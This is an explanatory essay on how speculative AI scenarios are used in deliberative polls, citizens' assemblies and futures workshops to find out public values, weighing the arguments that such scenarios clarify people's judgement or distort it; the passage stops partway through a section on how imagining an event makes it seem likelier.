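# Speculative AI futures in public deliberation about values

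## How deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and AI scenarios work

Speculative AI scenarios are structured accounts of futures that depend on AI capabilities or social conditions that do not yet exist. Researchers and public bodies use them to learn what ordinary people would want if such a future came. In Brussels, for example, about 20 residents worked through a scenario in which the city runs short of electricity and software agents decide which households keep their power. The residents discussed whom this hypothetical system should favour and which red lines its designers must not cross. They ranked households and values, and set conditions for putting those values into effect. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), who helped to run the exercise, describe it in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*. They think the format narrowed the problem that the residents could raise, and that the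 resulting principles risked being as generic as the ones experts write.

Value elicitation means finding out what people care about and how they weigh it. This is hard even with familiar subjects, and harder with a hypothetical AI system, because most people have no settled opinion about it and answer a bare survey question with a guess. A scenario gives them something to react to, but it may also lead them to a particular reaction, since the writer decides who suffers and what the system gets wrong.

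The Brussels group was a citizens' jury, which is a small citizens' assembly. Assemblies and deliberative polls are both mini-publics, which are groups of ordinary people, usually picked by lot to mirror a population, who learn about an issue and discuss it. The two formats produce different kinds of evidence and use scenarios differently.

### How a deliberative poll runs

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how America in One Room, a large deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019, was run.

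NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a stratified random sample of 526 registered voters, drawing people at random within categories so that the group would resemble the electorate. Before seeing any material, the voters rated 47 policy proposals in a questionnaire, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). They then received briefing papers with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked these papers for balance. From Thursday to Sunday, the voters met in moderated groups of about 13. The 90-minute group sessions alternated with plenary sessions, where panels of experts answered questions the groups had agreed on. Just before going home, everyone filled in the same questionnaire again, in confidence.

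Opinion can drift for reasons that have nothing to do with a weekend in a Dallas hotel. NORC therefore recruited a control group of 844 voters from the same national panel, who answered the questionnaire at about the same times but got neither the briefing nor the discussion. The estimated effect of deliberation is then:

(change among the deliberators) − (change in the control group)

Suppose support for a proposal rises from 40 to 55 per cent among the deliberators and from 40 to 43 per cent in the control group. The estimated effect of deliberation is then 12 points. In the Dallas case, the control group's views hardly changed. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average Republican and the average Democrat among the deliberators moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had split the parties most sharply.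 On a few questions, the members of one party shifted by as much as 40 percentage points.

The organisers of a deliberative poll collect private answers from several hundred people, a sample large enough for ordinary statistics. Participants do not have to agree with each other or defend their answers in front of the group. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes the shifts in opinion as "the conclusions the public would reach" with better information and more engagement. Nobody can observe what the public would conclude under those conditions, and a different briefing might have led to other conclusions. Fishkin, who invented the method, has directed or advised every poll that the lab counts, so most of the evidence about it comes from him and his collaborators.

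*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,088 Americans in which people discussed policy proposals from four earlier deliberative polls one-to-one with a chatbot. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move the way it had in the polls. Pressure from other people in the room therefore cannot fully explain the shifts in the polls, although a slant shared by the briefing papers and the chatbots could partly explain why the results were similar. Unlike the polls, the chatbots did not bring Republicans and Democrats closer together.

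The design measures the combined effect of the briefing, moderated discussion, expert answers and three days with strangers. If the briefing contains a story about future AI, comparing participants with the control group can't show how much of the change came from the story. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which researchers separated the effects of these parts, and people who got only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. That information was about policy, though, and a story may work differently. To isolate the story's effect, organisers would have to randomly assign different scenarios to different small groups and keep everything else the same.

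### How a citizens' assembly runs

A citizens' assembly ends by producing a joint text. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 733 assemblies, juries, panels and similar bodies between 1986 and October 2023. DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that promotes assemblies, reproduces this count in its manual, *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. The OECD's Deliberative Democracy Toolbox describes the usual sequence of an assembly.

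A public authority invites a large number of randomly selected people to take part, and a second lottery among those who volunteer produces a group that broadly matches the population. In the learning phase, the members agree on the values that will guide them and hear from experts and interested parties. They then weigh the evidence with the help of facilitators and look for common ground. The OECD distinguishes this from debate, in which people try to win, and from bargaining, in which they trade concessions. The members draft recommendations in their own words and adopt them by consensus or vote. In Snohomish County, Washington, for example, 40 residents spent three weekends considering their local government's use of AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Finally, the authority responds to each recommendation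 and gives its reasons.

An assembly can show what a varied group of informed people can agree on, and why. The reasons matter a lot when the subject is values, because nobody can tell from a questionnaire score of 7 out of 10 what the respondent was trying to protect. Assemblies are poorly suited to estimating what a population thinks. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a purely random sample of 523 people has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. The margin is about 15 points with 40 people and about 22 with 20. An assembly's sample is also not purely random, since the second lottery covers only people who said yes to the first invitation. Unless the organisers add questionnaires and a control group, as some do, nobody can tell how much the members' views changed or what changed them.

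*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a futures workshop whose organisers chose not to seek consensus because they thought it tends to suppress conflicting interests and minority views. They asked participants to imagine desirable futures ten years ahead and did not try to resolve their disagreements. A joint recommendation about advanced AI can hide similar disagreements, for example between members who feared the technology and members who only distrusted the council that wanted to buy it.

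### Scenarios, forecasts and fiction

That workshop was an example of participatory foresight, a loose family of exercises in which non-experts help to build, judge or respond to pictures of the future. Its advocates want to include people whom policy discussions usually leave out, which *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) describes as democratising planning. These exercises commonly use scenarios. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 papers that used scenarios to explore new technologies, 21 of them mainly about AI. They take a scenario to be a description of a potential future situation that can be traced back to current events, trends and policies.

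Unlike a forecast, a scenario does not commit its author to a date or a probability that events can prove wrong. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, says in her introduction to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* that the scenarios are "not predictions". Scenarios can still be useful for planning. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. They add that an official who is told something has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little from that forecast about whether a given policy would change the chance.

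Thought experiments work by stipulation. A philosopher who imagines a runaway trolley need not explain how it came loose, because the point is to isolate one consideration and hold the rest fixed. Discussion exercises on AI often work in much the same way. *Productive Discussion Moves in Groups Addressing Controversial Issues* (2026) describes a study in which 51 undergraduates, in groups of three, discussed five dilemmas about human-like household robots. Each group was told to reach a joint answer. Such a dilemma can clearly expose a conflict between two values, but it is a weaker guide to policy because it leaves out how the robots came to be in the house, who sold them and what the law allows.

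Science fiction has to hold a reader's interest, and its author can skip explaining how the present leads to the imagined future. Scenarios and science fiction still overlap. Scenario writers borrow freely from novelists, one method in the literature is called science fiction prototyping, and the Brussels organisers also used speculative fiction. A text counts as a scenario mostly because of how people use it. Participants should be able to ask which assumptions it rests on and what would follow if one were different.

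People who study the future also distinguish between possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. A possible future is one that nothing known rules out. A plausible future is a possible one with a coherent chain of causes leading to it from the present. A probable future is likely to happen, and a preferred future is one that somebody wants. In the Brussels scenario, software rations electricity. This is possible, and it is also plausible because one can trace steps towards it from automated systems already in use. It is less clear whether it was probable, and Pop Stefanija and Heyman themselves call their scenario "highly hypothetical". It was up to the residents to discuss whether anybody would prefer it.

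Barnett and colleagues report a related division of scenarios into those that address what will happen, what can happen, and how a chosen target can be reached. Backcasting addresses the third question, because participants start from a future they want and work back to the steps that would lead there. Mixing these questions makes participants' answers easy to misread. In workshops described in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026), organisers who were looking for people's core values also had groups place imagined AI agents on a timeline from 2025 to 2035. This is a reasonable way to start a conversation, but a participant who places an agent at 2027 has made an estimate, which doesn't show whether they want that future or are resigned to it.

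### Vividness and psychological distance

Two descriptions of the same future can affect a reader quite differently if one is more vivid, meaning more concrete, personal and easy to picture. A story in which your own appointment with a specialist is 14 months away because of cuts to medical training grants is more vivid than a statement that the cuts will reduce the number of specialists. The story comes from *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a system that helps people write such stories about their own lives.

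Adding a detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but, unless the detail is certain, makes that exact future less likely. The probability that two events both happen can never be larger than the probability of either one. A scenario with three independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, has only a 51 per cent chance of being right on all three. Readers who treat ease of imagining as a sign of likelihood will therefore overestimate the odds of detailed scenarios.

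Psychological distance is how remote an event feels. An event can feel remote because it is far off in time, far away in space, unlikely, or something that happens to other people. People tend to think of distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, so writers who want to make a risk feel closer usually add detail. But vividness is roughly a property of the text, while distance is something the reader feels, so a very vivid story about a mine in another country may not change a reader's sense of distance. Ashkinaze and colleagues measure felt closeness and policy attitudes separately. A person can come to feel that a risk is near and still think the government should do nothing about it.

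### Five tests of a scenario

People given different scenarios may state different values or back different policies. The scenario effect is the part of that difference caused by the scenario itself. If organisers assign scenarios A and B at random, the effect is the average answer under A minus the average answer under B. Organisers hand out scenarios hoping to have some effect, so an effect of zero would be odd. It is hard to tell a useful influence from a harmful one without first deciding which answers are correct.

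Hewitt and colleagues face a version of this problem when judging the influence of chatbots. They propose assessing how people change their minds, without specifying which way their views should move. Five tests apply a similar idea to scenarios.

The most basic test of a deliberation is whether participants understand more afterwards. Researchers have measured gains in knowledge in deliberative polls by asking factual questions before and after. Speculative scenarios are harder to assess because questions about the future don't yet have known answers. Participants can still learn how present AI systems work and what mechanism drives the story. But if they leave believing that the story's assumptions are established facts, their understanding has got worse, however much they remember.

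It also matters how many different considerations people take into account. Analysts can count the distinct ones that participants raise in transcripts or written answers, including those against their own position. A good scenario should increase this number, but a gripping story may reduce it if participants focus on the single harm it dramatises.

Organisers can also check whether people's policy choices fit their stated values. Someone who ranks privacy far above convenience but supports constant monitoring in the home for a slightly better heating schedule has either overlooked something or not yet said what they really care about. Across a group, ratings of values should predict ratings of policies better after the exercise than before. People can also become consistent by revising their values to suit a policy they have come to like, so it helps if organisers record the values first.

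The answers people gave after deliberating in the Dallas poll mostly did not last. Ten months later, their views on the most divisive proposals had moved much of the way back to where they began, and the remaining effect seemed to disappear once they were compared with the control group. The two groups' voting intentions still differed widely a year after the event, however. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this does no harm to public consultation, because its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and people return to their usual company and news. This argument is persuasive for advice on a tax proposal that a legislature will consider next month, but weaker when organisers present the answers as people's underlying values, to guide decisions about a technology for decades.

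The hardest test is whether participants' answers reverse under an equally plausible scenario. If 70 per cent favour a strict licensing system for AI after one scenario and 62 per cent after another, the scenario has an effect, but a government would still receive the same advice. If the second figure is 35 per cent, the organisers' choice of scenario determined the result. Even experts are sensitive to framing, which Sarma and colleagues note can shift estimates of the arrival date of human-level AI by ten to 15 years when the definition is held fixed. People outside the project should judge the scenarios equally plausible before anyone sees the results. Policy preferences may reasonably differ between scenarios, because a person who wants above all to keep humans in charge could favour light rules where AI is easy to control and heavy ones where it is not. A reversal in the underlying value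 would be much harder to justify.

No single test is enough, since effective propaganda can also teach people true facts and leave a lasting impression. If a scenario does well on several tests, it is reasonable to think it helped people work out what they value. There is little reason to think so if its results reverse, even if the participants enjoyed themselves and learned a lot.

### The positions in dispute

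Supporters of scenarios argue that people need to picture a possible future before they can weigh it. Barnett and colleagues write that concrete stories are particularly apt for helping laypeople form informed judgments about complex subjects. They also quote, with approval, a warning that scenarios are "always selective and political". Critics go further and argue that whoever selects the story has already made many of the value judgments, and that vivid detail hides this selection from participants. There is also disagreement about how much authority an assembly's results should have. The OECD's procedure requires a government only to reply with reasons, while DemocracyNext cites a 2021 survey in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom in which majorities of 55 to 71 per cent wanted governments to be obliged to carry out assemblies' recommendations. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign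 active in 2026, seeks to make citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. Who writes the scenario matters more when governments give more weight to an assembly's decisions.

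## The case that speculative scenarios help people work out what they value

Supporters of speculative scenarios think that people who have worked through a story about a possible AI system can say what they want from it more clearly, and with better reasons, than people who have only answered a survey question. Much of the support for this view comes from older research on other subjects, such as nanotechnology, environmental damage and bets in a Las Vegas casino.

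### Acting before a technology is fixed

David Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that while a technology is new, people can easily change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow". Researchers now call this Collingridge's dilemma, or the dilemma of control. In 1908, to take one of his examples, it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* traces the problem to the way technologies spread. Early versions are still changing, and a technology's effects become visible only when it is widely used and other parts of the economy rely on it. That wide use and reliance also make it hard to change.

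Supporters conclude that the public has to discuss a technology while it is still partly imaginary. Brey (2012) similarly argues in *Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* that ethicists who wait until the facts are known will find the technology much harder to steer. An early discussion needs some description of what the technology might become, and a scenario provides one.

Collingridge's own remedies included keeping several technical options open, making decisions easy to correct, and choosing technologies that still perform acceptably when somebody has made a mistake. He did not think the answer was to get better at predicting social consequences. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later writers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his work. By Collingridge's reasoning, a council that is unsure about an AI system for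 its benefits office should sign a short contract and keep its human caseworkers, which it can do without using speculative scenarios.

Defenders of scenarios can accept most of this. Keeping options open costs money, so somebody has to decide which ones are worth keeping. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge saw this as a choice for society, involving competing visions of what a technology is for. Comparing scenarios is one way to make that choice.

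People can also work out what they value without scenarios. Brey points out that some ethical issues are foreseeable whatever form a technology takes. For example, people knew early on that any nuclear power station would produce radioactive waste. He calls looking for such issues the generic approach and considers it more reliable, but he prefers forecasts because they also reveal issues that depend on particular devices and uses. The generic approach is a serious alternative for a citizens' assembly, whose members don't need a story to discuss who should answer for an AI system's mistakes.

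Early discussion also doesn't guarantee early influence. Genus and Stirling report a common criticism that public engagement stays at the margins while other people make the important commitments elsewhere, often even earlier. The argument from timing also applies only to decisions that are still open. If residents already use a chatbot every day, their experience of it is better evidence than their reaction to a story.

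### Preferences that people form while answering

Even at the right time, people may have no settled preference to report. Economic theory traditionally assumed that a person's preferences stay the same however somebody asks about them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic tested this assumption on gamblers at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes a typical pair of bets, played with chips worth 25 cents each:

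- The safer bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

On average, both bets are worth the same:

(11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9 chips

(2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9 chips

When the gamblers chose between the two bets, they picked each about equally often. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the riskier one higher about 88 per cent of the time. Of the people who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent still asked for more money for the riskier one. Slovic argues that naming a price draws attention to the money on offer, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, designed experiments to discredit this finding but found the same reversals.

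The effect also appears in questions of public policy. Slovic describes a study in which people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67 per cent wanted the programme that saved more lives. Another group saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. A minister could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether the public would pay for the extra lives, depending on which question was asked.

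Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences about complex and unfamiliar things on the spot. AI systems that nobody has built yet are very unfamiliar, so supporters of scenarios reason that organisers should give people good material for constructing their answers. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued along these lines about surveys that put a price on environmental damage. They wanted such a survey to work as "a kind of tutorial", with its designers acting as architects who help to build a defensible answer rather than archaeologists who dig up one that was already there.

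A constructed preference need not be arbitrary. Gregory and colleagues recount an experiment in which people rated how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, compared with a standard loss. The standard was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another, but the ratings were almost the same. The first group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times the standard and the second at 0.89 times, which implies values of about $910,000 and $8,900. Across all 34 causes, the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.94. These people seem to have had fairly firm views about which deaths were worse, but no real view of their dollar value.

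The same may be true of AI. Someone can care a great deal about being able to appeal to a human without knowing what this implies for how AI systems should be licensed. A scenario would help them apply that value to a case they have never encountered. This argument is easier to defend than the idea that scenarios give people new values.

However, if people build their answers from whatever is at hand, those answers may be artefacts of the material they are given. The cover text of a later book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, warns that people use the available cues "even when these cues lead us astray". For example, in one version of the Brussels story about rationing electricity, the software could cut off an elderly widow's heating, and in another it could save a hospital from a blackout. The two versions would probably lead to different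 discussions, even though they are about the same system.

Having to make a decision can also change people's preferences. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) measured how much people cared about various features of a job before they saw a choice between jobs, at the moment of decision, and again after a delay. As people moved towards one of the jobs, their preferences shifted to support it, then later returned to what they had been. An assembly that ends with a vote might temporarily shift its members' values to fit their recommendations in the same way. The experiment is also somewhat reassuring for supporters, because people had earlier preferences to return to. However, most people know a lot about jobs, and their preferences about advanced AI may be less firm.

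Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated the reversals between choices and prices by using experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A group discussing an imaginary future can repeat the exercise, but it can't get feedback from that future.

### How defenders answer the charge of artefact

One reply is that there is no neutral way to ask people what they value. *Values and preferences*, a review article, argues that if "constructed" just means sensitive to context, all preferences are constructed, and even a bare survey question provides a context. People given no scenario will also supply their own, often from a film. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, warns that fiction can anchor people to extreme or implausible stories. Film-makers also tend to give AI a robot's body, because an algorithm is hard to show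 on screen. A shared scenario that everyone can inspect and criticise may well do less harm than the ones people bring with them.

Defenders also recommend several contrasting scenarios. *From Prediction to Foresight* favours this over a single forecast, partly because a forecast can influence decision-makers and so help bring about what it describes. Contrasting scenarios can also help participants learn what they value. A participant who wants a right of appeal when the imagined system is careless, and still wants it when the system is nearly always right, has learned that they value the right for more than correcting errors.

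This only works for the assumptions that differ between the stories. If all four scenarios begin after the city has bought the system, nobody will find out whether the residents wanted it. *Let's Talk Futures* (Sanchez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on how people interact with computers and found that technology still drives most of the futures in that research, and that such visions often express the interests of people invested in the technology. Organisers can also bias the discussion by writing two extreme scenarios and a moderate one, so that the moderate one looks sensible by comparison.

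Gregory and colleagues suggest safeguards that organisers could apply to scenarios. Designers should first find out which aspects of the subject people care about, then describe the options in those terms. They should also leave out details that ought not to affect people's judgements. For example, people might value a damaged habitat more highly if a chemical company they detest caused the damage, although the law treats the culprit's identity as irrelevant to the habitat's value. A scenario about AI could likewise leave out the name of an unpopular company, unless the discussion is about that company.

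Slovic also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's work on informed consent. A doctor who explains and frames the options helps construct the patient's preference, and MacLean thought the doctor should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, though he had no simple rules for how. The moderators and scenario writers of a mini-public are in a similar position. Good procedure makes manipulation less likely, but it can't prove that the participants reached the right answer. Gregory and colleagues accept this for environmental values and propose to defend the results by the quality of the process.

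### How techno-moral scenarios work

Technology changes moral habits, but many scenarios change the technology and leave everybody's morals as they are today. Before mobile phones were common, it was normal to be out of reach for a day, and now it may call for an apology. The Dutch researchers Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding developed techno-moral scenarios to explore such changes. Boenink (2011), in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, distinguishes a technology's hard impacts, such as measurable effects on health and safety, from its soft impacts on people's roles, responsibilities, norms and identities. Researchers on a related project at 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, criticised ordinary scenarios for treating moral questions haphazardly and for describing worlds in which nobody disagrees.

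The original paper's example is biomedical nanotechnology (molecular-scale medical devices and materials) and the rules for experimenting on humans. Arnaldi's *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios* divides the method into three steps.

The writers first sketch the moral landscape, meaning what the technology could feasibly do, what beliefs and rules currently apply, and how people settled similar disputes in the past. For experiments on humans, the landscape includes informed consent, review by ethics committees, and the abuses that led to both.

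Next, the writers work out what controversy the technology might cause by setting its promises against the likely objections and adding each side's replies. Suppose doctors could implant a tiny sensor that would send a patient's data to researchers for decades. Supporters would promise faster cures. Critics would object that patients can't give informed consent to studies that nobody has planned yet. Supporters might answer that patients who benefit from other people's data owe something in return. Writers can draw on earlier debates for these exchanges, because arguments about new technologies tend to recur. Arnaldi suggests, for instance, that the history of doping in sport could inform a scenario about performance-enhancing drugs at work.

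In the third step, the writers weigh the arguments and choose one or more plausible ways the dispute could end. In one ending of the sensor story, people come to see sharing their medical data as an ordinary duty, like jury service. In another, regulators allow the sensors only in separately approved trials. The writers can then repeat the second and third steps, starting from the new rules, to move further into the future. They present the results as short stories about individual characters, and participants discuss whether they would want to live in those worlds.

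Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink also wrote a scenario study about genetic screening for susceptibility to common diseases, *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality*. An essay published by 4TU compares scenarios to art and literature. Its author thinks scenarios can provoke an emotional response, which participants then trace back to a value and examine. This is plausible, but there isn't much evidence for it. *Anticipatory governance and moral imagination* reports a public deliberation in which 57 participants used videos and online scenarios. It notes that there has been little empirical research on how to organise such exercises. Its qualitative analysis can show how people reason with a scenario, but finding out whether they reason better than they would without one would require a comparison group.

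Brey's main objection is that the method describes the moral issues likely to come up, which may differ from the ones that ought to. It could miss an important problem that attracts little public attention, such as software that slightly underpays thousands of benefit claimants. It could also include a controversy that rests on a misunderstanding of the technology. The method's inventors separate describing moral change from evaluating it, which is reasonable if participants do the evaluating. But participants can only evaluate the issues presented to them, so organisers still have to look for neglected ones.

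Drawing on past disputes is meant to limit what the writers imagine. It offers some protection against the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's charge, which Rebecca Roache disputes, that speculative ethics treats remote possibilities as if they were real. But the imagined controversies will resemble old ones, even if advanced AI raises new ones. Another objection, which follows from the method's own premise, is that people's values may have changed by the time the technology arrives.

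### Futures workshops and the democratic argument

Researchers usually write techno-moral scenarios, and the public responds to them. Writers in an older tradition object to this arrangement. The futurists Robert Jungk and Norbert Müllert complained in 1987 that "the man in the street has practically no say" in shaping the future, because politicians, industrialists and experts control it. *Public participation in futuring* (Barendregt, Bendor and van Eekelen, 2024) traces the democratic strand of futures studies back to writers like these.

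The argument is that people who imagine the future for others have power over them, because they influence which options look realistic and whose problems are included. If a company presents a future city where AI agents arrange all medical appointments, residents may discuss how the agents should behave but never whether they want them. Jungk and Müllert's remedy was the futures workshop, in which ordinary people imagine the future themselves.

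A futures workshop has three main phases. In the critique phase, participants list what is wrong with the present situation. In the fantasy phase, they turn these complaints into wishes and ignore practical limits such as money and current law. In the implementation phase, they consider those limits again, look for the parts of their vision that could work, and plan the first steps. The workshop starts from a problem in the participants' lives. A workshop on home care might start with rushed visits and a different carer every week, and might end with a plan that has no AI in it. An exercise that starts from a scenario about care robots is much less likely to produce such a plan. Genus and Stirling similarly complain that in European innovation policy, people tend to start from a favoured technology and then look for problems it might solve.

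In practice, futures exercises often fall short of the democratic ideal. Barendregt and colleagues searched English-language journals and found 85 papers describing futures exercises with members of the public. In most of them, the public took part alongside experts and decision-makers. Only ten papers reported that the organisers had sought a representative sample, and 15 did not explain how they chose participants. Most of the exercises took place in Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Barendregt and colleagues warn that inviting people is not enough to make an exercise democratic, since experts can still use their authority to influence the procedure and the outcome. It also matters when the public joins. *Highlighting key ethical issues determined from scenario creation*, from the TechEthos project on new technologies, describes a method in which the public contributes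 only in the third stage, after the project has created basic scenarios and experts have added to them.

The democratic argument differs from the others in concluding that people may have a right to help shape pictures of their future, even if doing so does nothing to clarify their values. This argument also counts against the most convenient format, in which organisers hand out a finished story. Arnaldi responds by revising the techno-moral method so that lay participants help write the scenarios, guided by set questions. He proposes four initial scenarios based on different approaches to responsibility: punishing those at fault, compensating victims, taking precautions, and sharing the job of steering the technology. This gives participants more control but makes the results harder to compare, because groups that write different stories are answering different questions.

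### What the position predicts

If scenarios help people work out their values, people given a scenario should raise more considerations and make policy choices that fit their values better than people given the same facts without a story. A change of opinion alone would not be evidence that scenarios help in this way. If scenarios mainly help people apply values they already hold, different but equally plausible stories should leave those values roughly the same, even when the stories change people's views on policy.

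Organisers could also test the defence of contrasting scenarios by giving several groups the same stories in different orders. If the defence is right, the groups should end up with similar views. If their answers mostly follow the last story they read, or the most dramatic one, adding more scenarios has not solved the problem.

Scenarios should also help most where people have the least experience. A story about AI agents running a government department should help participants more than one about a chatbot they already use at work. And if Jungk and Müllert were right about who controls the future, scenarios by ordinary people should contain problems and wishes that experts leave out. But if people given a blank page mostly reproduce the plots of familiar films, writing their own scenarios gives them less independence than advocates of these workshops hope.

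## The case that speculative scenarios distort public judgement

Critics think a story about future AI can change what people pay attention to and believe before anyone asks them what they value. Their philosophical arguments come from a dispute about nanotechnology. Most of their psychological evidence comes from experiments on students, and few of those experiments were about technology.

### From "if" to "then"

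Alfred Nordmann wrote *If and Then* (2007) when promoters of nanotechnology were promising brain implants, molecular factories and an end to ageing. He noticed a pattern in the ethical debate about these promises, in which a writer begins with a possibility ("if we could stop ageing") and ends with a demand on people alive today ("then we must decide now who has a right to the treatment"). By then the writer is treating the possibility as a fact without offering any evidence for it.

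If doctors could make people immortal, it would be reasonable to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But when people treat that hypothetical as fact, anyone who questions the research today seems complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Nordmann objects that speculative scenarios pass off remote possibilities as foresight and waste ethical concern, which he considers scarce. He also thinks people cannot coherently imagine being other than they are, so their verdicts on a transformed humanity mean little. This last objection has less force against most AI scenarios, in which the machines change and the people stay much the same.

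He contrasts this with the response to global warming. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, then looked for ways to slow it, without anyone calling for an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann's example of a neglected subject is deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors and severe depression but also affect mood. It already existed while ethicists were debating machines that might one day read thoughts. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) add remote patient monitoring, which they expected to transform relations between patients, doctors and hospitals, and they describe the neglect of such subjects as an opportunity cost. The trade-off is clear in a citizens' assembly, whose members have a fixed number of hours. If they spend a weekend on whether machines can suffer, they may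 never get to the software that already screens their neighbours' benefit claims.

### Roache's reply

Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that speculation is a red herring. She argued that people should focus on whatever would do most to protect or promote what is valuable, which depends on how good or bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. On this reasoning, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills ten million people, with an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, deserves more attention than a hazard that is certain to kill 2,000. Roache also argued that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance.

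Nordmann and Rip's point about opportunity costs is not really an objection to her approach, since comparing stakes and likelihoods is a way of taking them into account. Her approach is weak because somebody has to estimate those stakes and likelihoods. Nobody knows whether the chance of a given AI disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and a writer who wants more attention can always imagine a bigger disaster. It also matters whether discussing the problem now would make any difference. A very large risk that nobody can yet do anything about may deserve less of an assembly's time than a modest one that the local council could fix.

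### Now that some of the speculation has come true

AI was one of Nordmann's examples. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in 2006 that nobody could safely rule out human-level AI by 2050, so people should consider the possibility that it would arrive within 50 years. Nordmann answered that uncertainty is not a good enough reason to take something seriously, and he called the prospect "incredible". His list of if-and-then arguments also includes the proposal to rewrite criminal law so that courts could hold intelligent machines responsible.

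He was wrong about AI. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, used language models to draft most of their RAND study of AI forecasting, while human researchers directed the work and checked and revised the text. They report that the median expert in a large survey expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Prediction markets and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s for human-level AI, and some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. These estimates could all be too early, but human-level AI is no longer implausible.

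Nordmann's complaint about the reasoning is still valid. "Nobody can rule it out" was a poor argument for taking AI seriously in 2006, even though the conclusion turned out to be right. The argument would have applied equally well to immortality and to molecular factories that bring global abundance, neither of which has arrived.

Nordmann accepted that some extrapolations are reasonable, and he suggested a better test for recognising them. People could ask whether the vision guides research that somebody is already funding. Advanced AI now passes this test easily, because OpenAI's charter describes systems that can do most economically valuable work, and the company and its rivals are spending heavily to build them. The public can discuss that goal without first agreeing on when anyone will reach it. The test would still exclude a scenario such as uploading human minds to a computer if nobody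 were seriously working on it.

Roache therefore has the stronger argument on whether the public should discuss advanced AI at all. Nordmann is more useful on how to do it, because organisers who follow him would give participants the evidence for the "if" before asking about the "then". Armin Grunwald takes a position between them. He accepts speculation about future technology if its authors make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he classes it as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. An assembly could similarly treat a session on a city run by software as exploration and keep it separate from its advice on next year's contracts.

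Nordmann himself did not object to visions of the future that serve as "a backdrop for society to reflect upon itself". He thought people could explore a fictional world because they did not have to decide whether it was true. He therefore accepted much of what supporters of scenarios want. But his position depends on people being able to spend a day exploring an imagined future without coming to believe in it, and there is some evidence that they find this difficult.

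### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious match at the end of the season. Asking some students in both experiments to explain the imagined event as well made no further difference.

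Carroll attributed the results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found similar effects in 1982. After people imagined winning a contest or getting arrested, they believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

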